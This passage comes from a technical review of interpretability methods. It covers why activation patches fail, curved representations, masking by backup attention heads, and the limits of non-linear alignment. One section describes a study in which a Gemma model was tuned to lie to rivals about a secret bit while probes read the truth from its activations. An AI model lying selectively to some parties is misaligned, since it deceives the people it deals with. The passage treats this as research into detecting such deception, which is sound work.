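Liu and Chen also ran their test on the four models without planted pathways. They flagged a success if holding the neurons in their natural ranges removed more than one typical natural logit difference. For whole-vector patches, shifts and DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

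They then prevented DAS from using the main directions of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found, to see whether it could succeed using other directions. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one main direction excluded, DAS still succeeded on 24–33% of examples, but the test flagged none of the 2,232 successes. The genuine signal probably extends over more directions than they removed.

Qwen2.5-7B gave the only sizeable group of suspicious cases:

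| Task | Main directions barred | Flagged successes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1 | 49 of 154 |
| Agreement | 4 | 47 of 155 |
| Gender | 1 | 10 of 71 |
| Gender | 4 | 8 of 69 |

All of these were patches at the final token in layer 20. They relied on neurons that are active on natural inputs, but the patch had pushed those neurons outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the correct labels in an unmodified model. The test may also overstate how much a decision depends on the unusual activity, because later layers can react to the test itself.

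The low rates in the other models are evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it could miss the effects through attention that Tanyel and Ayvaz report.

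The choice in these tasks is between singular and plural or between "he" and "she", and neither involves a curved variable. The results therefore don't show how often a patch on a weekday circle or a number helix activates a hidden pathway. One intervention worth testing is Feucht and colleagues' steering of month answers, which worked only at ten times the natural radius. The test would need many more prompts than these experiments usually have. The 49 weekday prompts include only seven for each correct answer, far too few to estimate a neuron's natural range.

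## What a failed patch shows about a variable

When a patch fails, it is tempting to conclude that the network doesn't represent or use the variable. This argument has two premises:

1. If the network represented and used the variable, this patch would change the output as predicted.
2. The patch did not change the output as predicted.

The conclusion follows, but the first premise is easy to leave unstated. It concerns the patch as much as the network, and it can be false. For example, the horizontal patch on the seven-day circle usually fails even though the network uses the day perfectly.

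In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) draws a conclusion of this kind from shifts. Xun studied six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Even at the earliest point, a linear probe could read the variable almost perfectly. But in 43 of the 48 cases, adding the probe's direction to the activation had no clearly larger effect than adding a random one. Xun concludes that the variable is "increasingly written into the representation and increasingly ignored by the readout".

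The word "ignored" overstates the evidence, because a good direction for reading a variable can be a poor one for changing it, as with the unpenalised birth-year probe in Llama-2-7B. Elsewhere, Xun more carefully describes the null result as a test of whether reading directions also work for writing. The size of the shift also matters, because Xun's main measure uses a shift of length 1, which became relatively smaller as the variable's natural size along the direction grew by up to 57 times with training and scale. The results were also flat at the other strengths Xun tried, which partly answers this objection.

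### Absence, non-use and non-linear use

A linear patch can fail because a variable is absent, unused or used non-linearly. The variable is absent if the activation carries no information about it, and unused if the information is there but the later computation doesn't depend on it. It is used non-linearly if the later computation depends on it but no linear patch can swap it cleanly. A failed patch can't separate absence from non-use even in principle, because the output stays the same in both cases.

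To show that a variable is absent from an activation, a researcher needs evidence that nothing can read it from there, and one failed probe isn't enough. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a language model is given a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies, then tested it on conversations with rivals. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, the probe scored 0.006, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which made it look as if the model had stopped representing the truth.

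But with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. It had about twice as many examples, and the prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. The result still shows that the activations contain the bit, but Jayabahu did not test whether the model uses it.

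A small transformer trained on the board game Othello may represent the board without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) studied small transformers trained to predict legal moves. Even a one-layer model with a single attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from its activations. The paper concludes that this model does not use the board information to choose its next move. The intervention can detect use when it occurs, because it showed that the full eight-layer model used the board and gave similar results for a four-layer model. The one-layer model might still use the board in a form that the intervention missed.

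The result of a patch also depends on which representation of the variable the researcher patches. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months in base 10, not on the circle of months.

### How much a failure should change our minds

As an illustration, suppose researchers run 4,000 patching experiments, each on a different variable. The network uses half of the variables, and half of those have a curved representation. Patches fail 5% of the time if the variable is used and its representation is linear, 90% if it is used and its representation is curved, and 99% if it is unused.

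| Variable | Experiments | Failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| Used, linear | 1,000 | 50 |
| Used, curved | 1,000 | 900 |
| Unused | 2,000 | 1,980 |

Of the 2,930 failures, 950 involve a variable that the network uses, so given a failed patch, the chance that the network uses the variable is about 32%. A researcher who ignored curvature would expect only 100 failures among the 2,000 used variables. That would make 2,080 failures in total, and the researcher would put the chance at about 5%.

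The chance that a model uses a variable, given that the patch failed, depends heavily on how common curved representations are. If 10% of the used variables had curved representations, the chance would be 12%. If all of them did, it would be 48%, barely below our initial estimate of 50%.

Repeating the same patch on more prompts doesn't help much, because the curve is still there. A different test that handles curves properly can help a lot. Suppose this test fails 5% of the time when the network uses the variable and 99% of the time when it doesn't. If it also fails, and its errors are unrelated to those of the linear patch, the chance that the network uses the variable falls from 32% to 2.4%.

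### Other reasons for a failure

Curvature can make a patch fail by taking the activation off the manifold, where later layers may respond differently or not at all. A programming error can also make a patch fail. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers tried to switch on a feature by pushing along a matching direction, but the direction pointed the opposite way. The push moved the result into a region that a ReLU sets to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. With the correct sign, the effect was positive.

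The patched subspace may also miss part of the variable, as the horizontal axis does on the seven-day circle. Or the search may fail to find a suitable subspace even though one exists.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) gives an example of a failed search that used probes. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several possible answers and asked it to explain its reasoning. Just before the model wrote a wrong candidate's name, a small probe predicted that name 96.6% of the time. They later trained a more elaborate probe at many more positions, with thinking mode on, and only 2 of 12 training runs reduced the training loss. They rightly treat this as a failure of the probe, not as evidence that the activations lack the name.

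### Other components can mask the effect

A patch may also fail because another part of the network produces the same output. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who change one component at a time will systematically miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two signals, A and B, and both are 1. Setting only one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each looks unused, even though setting both to 0 changes the output to 0.

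Mueller also warns that causal dependence isn't always transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, removing a component can leave the final answer unchanged even if that component affects an important intermediate step.

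Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how to measure masking. They compare two patches of the same component, M. The usual one runs the network on a clean input, a, and gives the component the activation it has on a corrupted input, a′. The reverse patch runs the network on the corrupted input and gives the component its clean activation. If Y(a, M(a′)) is the output score when the input is a and the component's activation comes from a′, the two effects are

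NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE stands for natural indirect effect and PIE for pure indirect effect. Their difference is the interaction term:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

In the example where the output is the larger of two signals, suppose both signals are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. For signal A, the NIE is 1 − 1 = 0 and the PIE is 1 − 0 = 1, so the interaction is −1. The usual patch shows no effect because B alone keeps the output at 1.

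Vaidvanathan and colleagues found nearly this pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. The corrupted prompts contained no repeated name, so they gave no clue to the answer. For one attention head in layer 9, which copies the recipient's name to the output, the averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts were:

| Effect on the logit difference | Value |
|---|---|
| Reverse patch (PIE) | +2.575 |
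| Interaction (INT) | −2.281 |
| Usual patch (NIE) | +0.294 |

This head is the most important of the model's 144 heads when measured with the reverse patch. Its measured effect is only about a ninth as large with the usual patch, which places it twelfth.

The interaction term shows that the effect depends on the rest of the network, but not which part. The model has backup heads that an earlier study found only by disabling groups of heads. With the main name-copying heads disabled, the effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The effects of three others hardly changed, although their interaction terms were also negative.

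Using only the reverse patch would cause different errors. Some heads detect that a name appears twice, and later heads depend on this information. Inserting the detecting heads' clean activations into a corrupted run has almost no effect, because the rest of that run contains no repeated name. The usual patch, however, ranks all nine of these heads among the top 26. Patching in both directions is therefore safer.

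The interaction is zero if the later computation is affine (linear plus a constant) over the range that the four runs cover. Otherwise, it can be larger when the clean and corrupted activations are farther apart or the later computation is more curved. The curvature of the later computation is separate from the curvature of a variable's manifold, so masking can occur even when the variable lies on a straight line. The experiments patched whole attention heads, but the formula is simple algebra and also applies to patching a subspace.

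### Checks that separate the explanations

The quickest check is whether the patched network still gives sensible output. *Decodability is Not Causality* interprets an intervention on a true-or-false task only if the model keeps answering "True" or "False". If the model produces nonsense, the patch has had an effect, but that effect doesn't test the hypothesis.

A whole-vector patch is a good next step because it doesn't depend on finding the right subspace. Han and colleagues first tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B along the direction that most increased their probe's preference for another candidate. As a check, they steered at the point where the model writes its final answer, and this changed none of 400 answers. They had decided in advance that failing this check would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no conclusion about what the model uses.

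They then replaced the whole layer-20 activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another candidate's name in the same text. The model wrote the other name next in 70% of 397 cases. When the replacement came from a random position, the model did so in 8.6% of cases. When it came from another mention of the original name, the model still wrote the original name in 98% of cases, so the swap itself did little damage.

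If patching the whole vector works where steering failed, the site matters, but the result doesn't explain why steering failed. Han and colleagues mention a non-linear code, off-manifold steering, and a probe that missed part of the relevant subspace as possible explanations, all untested. They also note that the patch's success is close to expected, because the activation just before a name has to contain whatever the later layers use to produce it.

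A whole-vector failure is harder to interpret, since the variable may be stored at several positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe two film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moves the model's judgement about half as far as patching the whole layer. But if the two inputs have the same length, patching every position in a layer always reproduces the source's output exactly, so its success gives no information about any particular variable.

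The source should also match the base in everything except the variable. For "Two days from Monday is", a good source is "Two days from Thursday is". The inserted activation is then natural and has the desired value, so it can't be off-manifold at that site. But the patch replaces the whole vector, so it also copies anything else that changes with the day. For some variables, no matching input exists.

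If this replacement works, the researcher can try a linear patch of the variable's full span. For the averages of the seven days, that span has at most six dimensions. If the full-span patch works where a smaller one failed, the smaller subspace was missing part of the variable. If the full-span patch also fails, the rest of the activation may hold another copy of the day, or the natural activations may vary in ways that the averages don't capture. There may also be no suitable subspace, as in the onion code.

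None of these checks shows whether a search such as DAS could have found a linear subspace if there was one. Testing that requires a control network known to use a linear code, such as the 64-unit blank-token networks of Csordás and colleagues. The control should be similar in size to the original network and solve the task about equally well. If the search succeeds on the control, it is less likely to have missed a linear subspace in the original network, but that network could still either use a non-linear code or not use the variable.

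Planting a known signal applies the same idea with less work. Han and colleagues added the correct answer's embedding to the activations at different strengths. Their probe's accuracy rose from 22% with nothing added to 32% at a tenth of full strength and 98% at full strength. The probe can therefore detect a signal in that form, but the model's own signal might take a different form.

### Why a non-linear success may prove little

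If the checks suggest a non-linear code, the next step is to try a non-linear patch, though a flexible enough one can succeed on almost any network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow any invertible function in place of the rotation in DAS, and prove that any algorithm that solves the task can then be aligned with any network with perfect interchange accuracy.

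The proof makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- Some grouping of the neurons matches the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The two assumptions about activations roughly explain why this works. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough function can identify the inputs behind a patch and compute the answer the algorithm would give. Since some activation leads to that answer, the function can output that activation. The function then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

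Sutter and colleagues also showed that such functions can be learned. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of naming a recipient, and used reversible neural networks instead of the rotation. Interchange accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, it came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

In the example with 4,000 experiments, a failed linear patch left a 32% chance that the network uses the variable. If a non-linear patch would succeed whether or not the network uses the variable, its success leaves the chance at 32%.

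The theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names that were not in the training data, accuracy was low, so testing on new values is a useful safeguard. Han and colleagues saw something similar with probes. As they made a probe larger, its training accuracy rose from 30% to 96%, but its accuracy on new examples stayed between 16% and 19%, which is about chance.

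Another safeguard is to fix most of the patch's form in advance and test it where it ought to fail. Csordás and colleagues' scale-based intervention has a fixed formula, and it did much worse on the 64-unit control networks. Sutter and colleagues don't offer a general rule for how much flexibility to allow, and recommend deciding case by case. They find it intuitive that the linear maps, which follow the model's actual performance more closely, are more informative, but say they can't justify this formally.

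### Claims that researchers later reversed

Othello also provides a well-known correction, though it concerned the form of a representation and not its absence. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that linear probes were poor at reading the colour of each square from a transformer's activations, while non-linear probes did much better, which suggested that the board representation was non-linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then showed that the model linearly represents whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later measured linear probe accuracy at 74.5% for black and white, and 98.6% for mine and theirs.

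The original probes were trained to predict the wrong variable, a disc's colour rather than whether it belongs to the current player. A disc that belongs to the current player is black on black's turn and white on white's turn. To find its colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do.

The closest case to a reversal of the claim that a model does not use a variable comes from research on syntax. In an earlier study, Mycal Tucker and colleagues used a probe to edit the activations of a BERT language model fine-tuned to answer questions, so that the activations matched a different reading of an ambiguous sentence. The model's answers did not change as expected, which suggested that it did not use its representation of sentence structure.

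*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape et al., 2022) gives a likely reason. If an activation contains two copies of the same information, a probe may learn to read one while the model uses the other. Editing the activation through the probe then changes only the copy the model doesn't use. In the question-answering model, each half of the activation carried almost as much information about a word's place in the sentence structure as the whole activation did.

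Tucker and colleagues therefore trained new probes while randomly hiding parts of the activation, which forced the probes to use every copy of the syntactic information. Edits made with these probes gave evidence that some fine-tuned models do use syntax, and inserting syntactic information even improved a question-answering model. The earlier error came from redundancy, and the edits followed the gradient of a non-linear probe, so this is not an example of a linear patch failing on a curved representation.

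None of these corrections shows that curvature led a published paper to wrongly claim a variable was absent. The evidence for that risk comes from constructed examples, such as the seven-day circle, and from cases that researchers corrected within the same paper, as Csordás and colleagues did when both of their linear hypotheses failed.
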